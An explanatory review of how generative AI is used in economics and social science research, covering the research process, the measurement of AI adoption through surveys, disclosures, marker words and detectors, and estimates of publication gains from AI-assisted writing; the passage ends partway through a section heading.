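# Generative AI as a Research Technology in Economics and the Social Sciences: Effects on Output, Quality and Who Gains

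## How is social science research produced, and which parts can AI do?

Generative AI is software, chiefly large language models, that produces text, computer code or data analysis on request. Developers train a large language model to predict the next word of a text, then tune it to follow instructions. Economists and other social scientists began using these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at first for small jobs such as rephrasing a paragraph. By 2026 they could hand much of a project to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. Economists have also begun to measure how the technology affects the number and quality of papers in their own profession, and who gains from it. For example, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) follows the publications of more than 107,000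 researchers.

What AI can change in research depends on how researchers spend their time. A tool that speeds up writing does little for a scholar who spends most of the year collecting data.

### The making of an empirical paper

An empirical paper uses data to answer a question about behaviour or policy. In *Publishing Economics*, Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022) collected 241 articles from three leading economics journals. Of these, 53% were empirical, 35% were pure theory, and the rest were experiments or work on statistical method.

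Suppose an economist suspects that free school breakfasts raise attendance. The economist first turns this suspicion into a question that data can answer, and reads enough of the existing research to know that nobody has answered it already. The next step is to download enrolment files from a ministry, or apply for access to pupils' records and wait, then spend weeks matching schools whose names changed between years and deciding what to do about missing days. The economist then writes code, usually in a statistical language such as Stata or R, that turns the raw files into one clean table and runs the regressions.

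The first estimates are rarely enough. The economist needs a reason to believe that the change in attendance came from the breakfasts and not from something else that happened in the same schools in the same years. Economists call this the problem of identification. The result should also hold under other reasonable choices, such as leaving out the largest city or starting the data two years later.

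After estimating the results, the economist drafts the paper, presents it at seminars where colleagues look for flaws, rewrites it and submits it to a journal. If the editor does not reject it immediately, referees send comments, and the economist returns to the data and the text, often more than once. In practice, the steps do not always follow this order. The economist may need more data after a question at a seminar, or may abandon the idea after a single regression.

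### How papers are released and judged

Economists usually release a paper long before a journal accepts it. They post it as a working paper, also called a preprint, on a site such as SSRN or arXiv, or in the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. Anyone can then read and cite it, but no referee has vetted it. For example, Hadavand and colleagues released a first version of their study in the NBER series in August 2021. Its cover carried the bureau's standard notice that working papers are circulated for discussion and have not been peer-reviewed. The *Journal of Economic Literature* published the final version in 2024.

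Papers then go through peer review. Under the *American Economic Review*'s *Editorial Policy*, the editor gives each manuscript to a coeditor, who oversees the review and makes the decision. Referees see the author's name but remain anonymous to the author. The journal received 2,114 submissions in 2025 and published 115 papers. It rejected 34% of submissions without sending them to referees, according to the World Bank's *The State of Development Journals 2026*, an annual survey by the economist David McKenzie. The *American Economic Review* is one of the top five, the general journals that carry the most weight in economics careers, along with the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Together, the five accept about 6% of submissions.

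Publishing economics research takes a long time. Hadavand and colleagues measured the lags for articles that appeared in 2020 in four of the top five economics journals and in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. The average article took 26 months from submission to acceptance and 34 months from submission to publication. The figures were 14 and 23 months at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and 7 and 9 months at two general science journals, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Journals cause only part of the delay. In an older sample, from 2012 and 2013, nearly three-quarters of the articles at three of the top five went through three or four rounds of submission, and the slowest tenth spent 26 months with their authors and 18 with the journal. These figures count time only from submission to the journal that accepted the paper,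 so they leave out time spent at journals that had rejected it.

These lags determine how soon an effect of AI can show up in journals. A paper submitted to one of those economics journals in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, would have appeared in October 2025 if it took the average time. Working papers show changes in researchers' habits much sooner, but they have not been peer reviewed.

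The quality of papers is harder to measure than their number. Citations are the most direct sign that other researchers found a paper useful, but they accumulate slowly. The 2012–13 articles collected 70 citations on average over their first eight or nine years, and half collected 44 or fewer. Filimonovic and colleagues leave them out because citations can't yet measure the quality of papers from 2023 onward. Like many others, they use journal placement, the standing of the journals that publish a researcher's papers. One measure of standing is the impact factor, the average number of citations received in a given year by papers the journal published in the previous two years. Another is the SCImago Journal Rank (SJR), which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. Filimonovic and colleagues hold every journal's SJR at its 2019 value, so a rise in an author's average means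 the author has moved to higher-ranked journals, not that the journals' scores have changed.

Journal placement is still a rough measure. McKenzie points out that citation counts vary more within journals than between them. Even a paper in a prestigious journal can attract almost no readers.

### What the tools could do, from 2022 to 2026

The first chatbots could help with parts of almost every step of research but could not complete any step. *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023) sorted dozens of uses into six areas: ideas and feedback, writing, background research, coding, data analysis and mathematical derivations. Korinek found chatbots most useful for "micro-tasks", which are too small to be worth explaining to a human assistant. One of his examples is writing out the first-order conditions of an optimisation problem (the equations that hold at its solution). An assistant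 would take too long, whereas a chatbot answers immediately and makes only occasional mistakes, which an economist can tolerate.

In 2023, the standard version of ChatGPT could handle about 3,000 words at a time, less than most papers contain. Its training data stopped in September 2021, and it could not look anything up. It also stated falsehoods confidently, a fault known as hallucination, and often invented references. Dawid, Harting and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, cite a large test in which GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, made up 78% to 90% of its citations when it had no database to search. Korinek advised economists to let AI generate material but to evaluate it themselves.

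For the breakfast study, a chatbot of early 2023 could suggest reasons why attendance might rise, draft a few lines of Stata and smooth the introduction, but it could not open the attendance file. During 2023, paying ChatGPT users gained an add-on called Advanced Data Analysis, which let them upload a file. ChatGPT then wrote code, ran it in a closed environment and displayed the result. Korinek lists file conversion and regressions among the jobs it could do. The economist no longer had to copy code back and forth, but still directed each step.

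According to Korinek's *AI Agents for Economic Research* (2025), reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived in September 2024 and were far more reliable than earlier models at mathematics and difficult code. Chatbots that could plan a series of actions and use tools such as web search followed in December 2024. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and corrects whole programs from a description in plain English. The new tools also included "deep research" systems, in which one agent splits a question into parts and sends others to search for each. Korinek judged that these systems could do a literature review in under an hour, a task that used to take weeks, but noted that they sometimes missed the most important papers, especially in new fields.

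Soon afterwards, researchers began using agents for the slow middle of the research process, the data and the estimates. Afonso, Galiani and colleagues had agents update a database of tax breaks for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Using agents to build economic datasets*, 2026). The agents followed fixed coding rules and had to record a source for each entry. They drew on 129 sources and filled all 22 descriptive fields, but left gaps in the six kinds of numerical estimate. The work cost about as much as a few hours of a research assistant's pay, the price of an ordinary AI subscription.

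Economists used to try a handful of regressions, but AI agents can now easily try many more. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite the code to improve a score, once the researcher has fixed the data and the target. A reader who sees only the best version cannot tell how many others the agent tried. The paper proposes logging every attempt, limiting where and how long the agent may search, and running a final test on data not used in the search.

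Dawid and colleagues have combined these steps in one system. Their paper first appeared in 2025, and the October 2026 version describes seven teams of AI agents that work from the research question through literature, model, data, code and estimation to the written report, with an economist reviewing each stage. In 26 complete runs, the system produced a first prototype within hours, meaning a model, a dataset and an estimate, or else a recorded explanation of why no estimate was possible. Domain experts still have to decide whether the model makes sense. Humans check each stage because errors can carry over into later ones. An invented citation at the literature stage can become an assumption of the model, and a misread data series can become a result.

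Korinek wrote in August 2025 that agents could not yet investigate independently. A year later that was out of date in at least some fields. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a topic but no ideas, and within weeks had more notes, proofs and paper-length drafts than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Their subjects were optimisation theory and physical science, so the result does not directly show what agents can do in economics. Agents now write entire economics papers too, of varying quality.

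AI cannot do some steps, and researchers may not be allowed to use it for others. An agent cannot obtain a ministry's permission to use pupils' records, and an economist who has the records may not be allowed to send them to a commercial AI provider, which would process them on its own computers. Dawid and colleagues run all their models locally for this reason. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, divides knowledge work into production (making the output), verification (checking that it is correct) and judgement (deciding whether it was the output one wanted). AI has cut the cost of production in particular.

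### The time budget and the bottleneck

Filimonovic and colleagues, following the economist Gary Becker (1965), treat research as a problem of dividing up time. A researcher has a fixed number of working hours in a year, and each paper needs some of them for thinking, some for data, code and analysis, and some for writing and revision. These activities cannot replace one another, since nobody can publish a polished text without results. The slow activities therefore limit the gain from speeding up the fast ones.

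A little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Set the time that one paper takes today at 1. Let s be the share of that time that goes into tasks AI can speed up, and let k be how many times faster AI makes them. The remaining tasks still take 1 − s, and the accelerated ones now take s/k. The same working hours therefore yield more papers by the factor

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Engineers call this expression Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. If an economist needs 1,000 hours for a paper, 400 of them for writing and coding, and AI makes those tasks three times faster, they take 133 hours instead. The paper then takes 733 hours, and the economist can complete 36% more papers. If AI did the writing and coding instantly, the other 600 hours of work would remain, so output could rise by 67% at most.

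| Share of time AI can speed up (s) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +15% | +22% | +25% |
| 40% | +36% | +56% | +67% |
| 60% | +67% | +117% | +150% |
| 80% | +114% | +257% | +400% |

Output depends more on how much of the work AI can do than on how fast it does it. Extending a threefold speed-up from 40% to 60% of the work raises output as much as cutting the time for the original 40% to zero. The step from chatbots to agents therefore matters a great deal, because chatbots mainly sped up drafting and writing small pieces of code, while agents add data collection and estimation to the share s. To double output, AI has to take over at least half of the hours, however fast it is.

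Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report economist Charles Jones's version of the same calculation for a whole economy: if machines did all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 50%. Their own model of science has no such ceiling, because it multiplies the productivity of four stages (finding questions, finding ideas, designing tests and running them), so doubling any one doubles the total. The ceiling holds if AI only saves hours on some tasks. But if AI leads researchers to better questions, every later hour is worth more, and the gain can exceed anything in the table, though it might not show up in a count of papers.

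Time spent checking AI output reduces the gain. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. The scientists were not economists, but the same calculation applies. The economist in the example saves 267 hours per paper. If a quarter of that goes into checking, the paper takes 800 hours, and the gain in output shrinks from 36% to 25%.

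The formula also assumes that the economist spends every saved hour on further papers. Filimonovic and colleagues note that researchers can instead keep the number of projects constant and use the time to improve each one, with a stronger analysis or a more ambitious question. They may also do some of both, finishing weak projects they would once have abandoned while putting extra work into the most promising one. Or they can work less. A count of papers captures only the additional papers. Journal placement may reflect some of the improvement in quality, but neither measure captures extra free time, so a researcher whose output stays flat may still have gained a good deal from AI.

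### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a researcher's output before and after ChatGPT does not isolate the effect of AI, because output also changes for other reasons, such as researchers gaining experience or journals publishing more papers in some years than in others. Economists often address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group exposed to something with the change in a similar unexposed group.

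In an invented example, researchers who took up AI published 2.0 papers a year before ChatGPT and 3.0 after it, while similar researchers who did not take it up went from 1.5 to 1.8. The first group gained 1.0 paper and the second 0.3. Assuming the first group would also have gained 0.3 without AI, the estimated effect of AI is the remaining 0.7 papers a year. Filimonovic and colleagues use a version of this method that compares growth rates, which suits groups that start from different levels. In the example, output grew by 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, and 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25, an estimated effect of 25%.

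The estimate is valid only if, without AI, both groups would have grown at the same rate. Researchers can check whether they did so in the years before ChatGPT, which would make the assumption more believable. But the groups could still have diverged afterwards for reasons other than AI. If many of the AI users also won grants in 2023 and hired assistants, the method would count the assistants' work as an effect of AI. If some members of the comparison group used AI without the researchers knowing, that group's 20% growth would already include some of the effect, and the estimate of 25% would be too low.

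## How widely do economists and social scientists use AI, and how can one tell?

Most economists and other social scientists now use generative AI somewhere in their research. In two 2026 surveys, more than 80% of respondents had done so. Detection software finds at least one AI-written passage in a quarter to a half of recent economics working papers, but only about 5% of NBER working papers disclose AI use. The figures differ because they measure different things and each method has its own errors.

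### Surveys

The simplest way to measure AI use is to ask researchers. In June 2024, two large German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, invited all their employees to take an anonymous survey about AI. In the Max Planck Society's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), Marina Chugunova and colleagues analysed complete answers from 6,215 researchers, of whom 25.9% used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never used them for work. The most common uses were testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers. Researchers used AI more for the tasks that took up most of their time, which is where faster work raises output most.

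The sample covers every field, so it is weak evidence about economics in particular. The questions were about AI tools in general, so some answers may refer to software older than ChatGPT. The share of respondents who use AI also doesn't show how many use it well. When the team showed respondents a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it, only 21% wrote one that worked at least once in ten attempts.

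Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, about a fifth of them economists, from February and March 2026. Of the respondents, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent such as Claude Code. Regular use of coding agents was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 4% among education researchers.

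A smaller survey had similar results. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American society for policy researchers, collected 322 responses in April and May 2026 (*2026 AI Survey*, 2026). APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* reports that 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT in the past year, and 12% had used no AI tool. A third used AI daily or almost daily, and another third at least once a week.

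Surveys overstate AI use when users are more likely to respond than non-users. Anthropic recruited its respondents by offering access to paid Claude accounts, which probably attracted people already curious about AI. If users were twice as likely to respond as non-users, a true share of 68% would appear as 81%. However, the respondents resembled an earlier sample recruited with a more general invitation, which makes a gap that large less likely.

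The wording of the question matters at least as much. In Anthropic's survey, 81% of respondents said they had used AI in research at least once, and 20% of the same group said they used a coding agent more than once a week. The second question covered only agents that run in a code editor or a command line (a window in which programmers type instructions), so it left out people who use agents only through ordinary desktop apps. The 20% figure is also dated, since many economists may have started using agents after March 2026.

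### Authors' own statements

Some authors state in their papers that they used AI, often naming the tool and the task. These statements are almost never false, since an author gains little by inventing one, so counting them gives a minimum estimate of how many papers used AI. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, found that the share of NBER working papers with such a statement rose from zero to about 5%.

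Disclosure statements are more common in other working-paper series. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched the economics section of arXiv and 23 series from universities, central banks and research institutes. In the institutional series, the share of papers with a statement rose from zero in 2022 to about one in six in 2026. Across all 24 series, it reached about one in five between July and October 2026. The NBER figure may be lower partly because Wallsten looked for statements in the acknowledgments, while Fourie searched the full text. Disclosure habits also vary between series, and Fourie found that a few series accounted for most of the variation.

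How many authors disclose AI use depends partly on what journals and publishers ask them to report. The American Economic Association wants authors to report even AI editing, while the *Journal of Labor Economics* asks only about writing and substantial rewriting, according to Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026). Many academic publishers exempt copyediting, according to *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025). In engineering, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 3.7% of articles from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration.

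Authors may also choose not to disclose that they used AI because they expect readers to think less of them. Fourie cites experiments in which observers penalised workers who used AI. Fourie's model predicts that larger teams disclose more readily, because a joint statement does not reveal which author used the tool. But when Fourie compared papers by the same economist, the number of authors made no detectable difference to disclosure.

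### Marker words

Marker words can indicate AI use without authors having to report it. Language models overuse certain words, the best known being "delve", and the frequency of these words in published papers jumped after ChatGPT's release. Filimonovic and colleagues use this method, and how they selected their marker words shows both its strength and its limits.

They began with 65 terms that earlier studies had linked to AI-written text. Most are stems, so "delv" matches "delving" and "delved". Some, such as "tapestry" and "groundbreaking", are rare in research papers. Others, such as "while" and "significant", are among the most common words in social science, and a rise in "while" would be hard to attribute to any particular cause.

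The team then counted each term in the titles and abstracts of its own sample of English-language journal articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. They kept only terms whose frequency at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. A word that was already common can gain thousands of uses without tripling. The researchers chose 2021 and 2025 to avoid the transition period, since many papers published in 2023 were largely complete before ChatGPT existed.

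Twelve terms passed. Their frequency was fairly stable through 2022 and then rose in all three fields, in most cases from about the third quarter of 2023. That is surprisingly early given how long journals take to publish, so Filimonovic and colleagues infer that some authors were using ChatGPT to revise or polish manuscripts that were already far along. They classify a researcher as an AI-assisted writer if the twelve terms make up a larger share of the researcher's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022.

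This method misses AI-written text that authors have edited. If an economist has ChatGPT rewrite an abstract and then changes "delves into" to "studies", the method won't detect the AI use, and many authors now know which words to delete. It can also miss a short abstract written entirely by a chatbot, because the abstract may contain none of the twelve terms.

A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to AI and be mistaken for a sign of AI use. "Systemic" is on the list of 65 candidates, but more economists would use it after a banking crisis even without AI. Authors can also pick up a phrase from papers they read, including papers written with a chatbot's help. One partial remedy is to compare marker words with control words that AI does not tend to overuse. Maryam Feyzollahi and Nima Rafizadeh did this for 25 leading economics journals over 24 years, as described in UMass Amherst's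 *Study Finds Accelerating Adoption of AI Language Models in Economics Research Papers*. The comparison corrects for changes that affect all vocabulary, but not for a marker word that becomes popular for other reasons.

Differences in writing style between countries and disciplines also produce false positives. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, Wu and Yao (2026) found that measuring all journal abstracts against one pooled baseline made ordinary differences in style look like AI use, which greatly overstated AI use in some regions. Separate baselines for each field and country were much more accurate. Filimonovic and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing each researcher with their own earlier writing.

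### Trained detectors

A detector is a program trained to distinguish AI text from human text. It evaluates the whole passage, so deleting a few telltale words is less likely to prevent detection. Economists have mostly used Pangram, a commercial detector.

Pangram's developers start with text that people wrote before language models could have written it, then have a language model imitate each piece. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, illustrates this with an economics paper. The model receives the paper's title, the section name and the first 60 words of a passage, and must continue for about 550 words in the same scholarly tone. Because the human and AI continuations share a subject and a starting point, a neural network trained on many such pairs has to learn how AI writes rather than which subjects it tends to write about.

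The developers then run the network on human texts that it has not seen. If it mistakes some of them for AI, they add these texts to the training data and train the network again to reduce such errors. Finally, they set a high cutoff, and Pangram labels a passage as AI only if the network's score for it exceeds that cutoff. A higher cutoff protects more human authors from false accusations but lets more AI text through.

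Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram against three other detectors. They collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and had four language models imitate each one. The table gives each detector's error rates when it labels a passage as AI at a score of 0.5 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the range across the four language models.

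| Detector | Human passages labelled as AI | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free, open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa catches most AI text only because it labels almost all text as AI. Its training text came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to make it look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

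The test has two gaps that matter for research papers. It included no academic writing, only passages from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. A language model also wrote the entire text of every AI passage, whereas many economists use AI to polish their own drafts.

Zero errors in 1,992 passages is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a rate that low can add up over a 12,000-word paper, which has 40 windows of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags 0.15% of human-written windows, and the errors are independent, about 6% of entirely human-written papers will have at least one flagged window. At GPTZero's rate of 0.7%, about a quarter will.

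Goldsmith-Pinkham ran the AI-text detector Pangram on every NBER working paper and on the economics papers on arXiv. Pangram found AI text in almost none of the 2022 papers, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human-written economics papers for AI text. In the most recent data, about 25% of NBER papers and almost 50% of arXiv papers contained at least one 300-word window that Pangram classified as AI. Most of the rise came in 2025, when AI agents arrived. Pangram gave Goldsmith-Pinkham $5,000 in free credits for the research, of which about $3,000 was spent on these papers. Goldsmith-Pinkham reports no other connection to the company.

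Biomedicine shows a similar jump at a lower level. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* applied Pangram to articles from 13 major journals and found almost no AI text from 2021 to 2024, then at least one AI passage in 12.4% of articles from 2025. Published articles like these lag behind working papers.

The economics figures do not mean that AI wrote a quarter or a half of the papers. One window of 300 words is 2.5% of a 12,000-word paper, and a flagged window may also contain much human writing. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer reports testing Pangram on mixtures of human and AI text. It rated a passage with 23% AI text as 100% AI, and in dozens of trials it never returned a mixed result.

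AI detectors can also flag text because AI edited it. In *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, Saunders (2026) describes how the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*. Pangram scored the essay above 70%. The score cannot show whether the argument was Hausmann's own. This is a minor problem for counting how many economists use AI on their prose, since editing is a use too, but a serious one for anyone who takes that count as a measure of how much AI writes.

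### How false alarms change an estimate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 working papers contain AI text and a detector flags all 100. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 papers without AI text, and the estimated share is 10.9% instead of 10%. If the rate is 5%, it wrongly flags 45 papers, the estimate rises to 14.5%, and nearly a third of the flagged papers contain no AI text. The table repeats the calculation for other true shares.

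| True share of papers with AI text | Estimate at 1% false positives | Estimate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 25.8% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% |

False positives inflate the estimate most when AI text is rare. If the true share is 2%, a false-positive rate of 5% makes the estimate more than three times the true share, whereas at a true share of 50% the same rate raises the estimate only slightly. Missed papers lower the estimate. If the detector in the example misses 20 of the 100 AI papers and has a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimate is 8.9%, below the true share of 10%.

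Rates in this range occur in practice. In medicine, *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged between 0 and 2.2% of each month's articles before generative AI was in common use. The same detector flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors disclosed using a language model, though some of those authors may have used it very lightly.

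The rise that Goldsmith-Pinkham found, from almost nothing to a quarter or a half, is real unless the detector's false-positive rate rose, because a constant rate would not produce an increase. That rate may have risen a little if economists have started to write more like the chatbots they read every day, but only a very large change in their writing could explain the whole increase.

### Uses that leave no trace in the text

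About a quarter of NBER papers contain a passage that Pangram classifies as AI-generated, and about one in twenty discloses AI use. Even if every paper with a disclosure were among the flagged ones, about four in five flagged papers would have none.

Papers with a statement and papers flagged by a detector barely overlap. Fourie checked economics working papers from 2023 onward for both signs, using Goldsmith-Pinkham's detector, which was built for economics papers, instead of Pangram. Only about one in seven papers with a statement was flagged, and only about one in eight flagged papers had a statement. The two groups are therefore about the same size, and counting papers with either sign gives about twice as many as counting one sign alone.

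The content of the statements helps explain this. In about four-fifths of those specific enough to classify, the authors had used AI for coding, data preparation, literature search, analysis or mathematical derivations, sometimes alongside writing. The uses other than writing need not change the wording of the introduction. Conversely, an author who has a chatbot smooth a few paragraphs may see no reason to mention it.

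Traces in a paper's text show AI-assisted writing, but not whether a researcher used AI for coding, analysis or ideas. An economist who has an agent clean the attendance files and run every regression, then writes the paper alone, leaves no such trace. This is probably common. In Anthropic's survey, the top use of AI was writing code to analyse data, reported by 97% of coding-agent users and 77% of other AI users. Only a third of all AI users had ever had it draft prose. Text-based measures therefore count many AI users as non-users, so Filimonovic and colleagues describe their results as covering only AI-assisted writing.

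Fourie also tested whether economists' choice of statistical corrections could reveal AI's help with the analysis. These corrections guard against results that look significant by chance when an economist tests many hypotheses at once. Language models tend to suggest general-purpose corrections, such as the Holm procedure, while economists tend to prefer others, such as Romano–Wolf. A surge in Holm corrections could therefore have been a sign of AI use, but the procedure appeared in well under 1% of papers, and its link with disclosed AI use disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist.

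## Do researchers who write with AI publish more?

Researchers whose papers show signs of AI-assisted writing publish more than similar researchers whose papers do not, and the gap has widened every year since ChatGPT appeared. Three economists at the University of Basel, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, estimate that it was about 72% in the social sciences in 2025. They published their first estimate in October 2025 in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) and repeated the work a year later with more researchers and more years. A group at Cornell and Berkeley counted preprints instead of journal articles and found gains of 36% to 60% by the middle of 2024.

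### How the Basel economists built a comparison group

Comparing AI users with everyone else would be misleading, because the people who took up AI were already publishing more. In the Basel data, researchers who later wrote with AI averaged 1.21 papers in 2022, 52% more than the 0.80 averaged by the others, although ChatGPT was available only in the last month of that year. Hao and colleagues made this kind of comparison across six broad scientific fields, counting AI tools older than ChatGPT as well, and found that scientists with at least one AI-assisted paper published 67.4% more than the rest. Filimonovic and colleagues point out that the comparison did not adjust for year, field or the researchers' characteristics, so some of the gap may have existed before they used AI.

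The October 2026 version of the Basel study starts from the peer-reviewed articles that Scopus, a large bibliographic database, lists for 2019 to 2025. These articles cover economics, psychology and the other social sciences, such as sociology, education and law. The team counted each researcher's articles in each year, including years with none. It classified a researcher as an AI-assisted writer if the twelve marker words became more frequent in their titles and abstracts after 2022.

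The team then tried to match each AI-assisted writer with a researcher whose writing showed no such rise. They estimated each person's probability of becoming an AI-assisted writer, called a propensity score, from their record before ChatGPT: papers and journal placement in each year, career length, field, gender, coauthors, and how different the main language of their country is from English. They paired people with similar scores, excluding pairs whose number of papers or journal placement differed much in any year from 2019 to 2022. The matched sample has 107,418 researchers, of whom 14,729 work in economics.

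After matching, the two groups had published the same average number of papers in each of the four years before 2023. That average fell from 0.85 in 2019 to 0.64 in 2022. Matching also removed many of the most prolific AI-assisted writers, which lowered their group's 2022 average from 1.21 papers to 0.64. This was probably because few equally prolific researchers had kept their old vocabulary. The results therefore describe people who publish a paper about every year and a half, and apply less to the most prolific researchers.

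### From a coefficient to a percentage

The team estimated the gap between the two groups with this equation:

E[Yᵢₜ] = exp(δᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖWᵢDₖₜ + γ₁Cᵢₜ + γ₂Sᵢₜ)

- E[Yᵢₜ] is the expected number of papers by researcher i in year t.
- δᵢ is a constant for each researcher, which absorbs lasting differences such as talent or a light teaching load.
- λₜ is a constant for each year, which absorbs changes that affect everyone, such as a general rise in publishing.
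- Wᵢ equals 1 for an AI-assisted writer and 0 for anyone else, and Dₖₜ equals 1 when year t is year k.
- Cᵢₜ is the researcher's number of coauthors that year, and Sᵢₜ equals 1 if the researcher published a paper alone that year.

The sum runs over every year except 2022, the reference year. Each βₖ measures how much larger the gap between the two groups was in year k than in 2022.

The exponential makes each term multiply the expected number of papers, so a coefficient β changes output by 100 × (exp(β) − 1) per cent. The estimate for 2025 is 0.5413. Since exp(0.5413) is 1.718, AI-assisted writers published 72% more than their past record and the comparison group's growth would predict. In the invented example, where output grew by 50% in one group and 20% in the other, β would be 0.223, which corresponds to a 25% difference (1.5/1.2 = 1.25).

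Economists estimate the equation above with a method called Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, which needs no adjustment to include years when a researcher published nothing. A more familiar method would take the logarithm of each researcher's output, but zero has no logarithm. An average of 0.64 papers means that at least 36% of the researchers published nothing in 2022.

### The gain in papers

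AI-assisted writers published 19% more than the comparison would predict in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Their output relative to that prediction grew by a factor of about 1.2 each year. The sampling error in the 2025 figure is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 75%. For economists alone, the figure was 69%.

The gain is modest in number of papers. The average matched researcher published 0.64 papers in 2022, so a 72% increase adds 0.46 papers a year, or about one every two years. This assumes that, without AI, these researchers would have published as much in 2025 as in 2022.

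Because of publication lags, new projects probably explain little of the 2023 gain, and Filimonovic and colleagues advise caution about that year. The later rise could come from better tools, from practice, or from the publication of papers begun in 2023. The estimates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all three would widen the gap over time.

The team repeated the analysis with other ways of classifying and matching researchers. The table gives the gain in 2025 under each.

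| Change to the method | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 72% |
| Classify authors only by the papers they wrote alone | 52% |
| Require more varied vocabulary as well as more marker words | 68% |
| Give later papers more weight when classifying authors | 73–75% |
| Use marker words that at least doubled in frequency, not tripled | 59% |
| Use marker words that at least quadrupled | 85% |
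| Leave out the 5% of AI-assisted writers with the smallest rise in marker words | 66% |
| Leave out the 10% with the smallest rise | 59% |
| Require closer propensity scores | 73% |
| Match on propensity scores only | 62% |
| Drop comparison authors who had worked with a future AI-assisted writer before ChatGPT | 81% |
| Drop comparison authors who worked with one at any time | 88% |

The lowest estimate, 52%, comes from a check that uses only single-author papers. Coauthors share a title and an abstract, so if one of them polishes the abstract with ChatGPT, the marker words count towards the classification of everyone on the paper. The check avoids this problem, but it covers only researchers who published alone both before and after ChatGPT's release, an unusual group, and it classifies them from very little text.

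The highest estimate, 88%, excludes comparison authors with a coauthor who uses AI. Those authors may finish papers faster too, which would make the gap between the two groups look too small. Excluding them raises the estimate, as one would expect if this happened. But the remaining comparison authors have fewer connections and may have published less for other reasons.

To check whether the marker words pick up a real change in writing, Filimonovic and colleagues measured how long each abstract runs before repeated words push the share of different words below a fixed level. Before 2023 the measure moved in parallel for the two groups. It then rose faster among AI-assisted writers, by nearly 1.5% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. The twelve marker words alone are unlikely to have produced such a broad change.

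All these versions use the same database and basic comparison, so the range from 52% to 88% shows how much the answer depends on the team's choices. It does not cover errors common to all the versions, such as a difference between the groups unrelated to AI.

### More coauthors and more papers written alone

AI-assisted writers' number of coauthors also rose relative to the comparison group, by 7% in 2023, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, using the same conversion of the coefficients. More coauthors usually means more papers, but the main equation holds the number of coauthors constant, so the 72% is in addition to any gain from having more of them.

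Papers with one author rose more, but later. Their number did not clearly change in 2023, then rose 13% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. The rise was from a low base, as only about one in eight of the matched researchers had published anything alone between 2019 and 2022. Filimonovic and colleagues suggest that AI makes it easier to combine several people's drafts and also replaces some of the writing help a lone author would otherwise need. They did not test either explanation directly.

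### What changed from the first version

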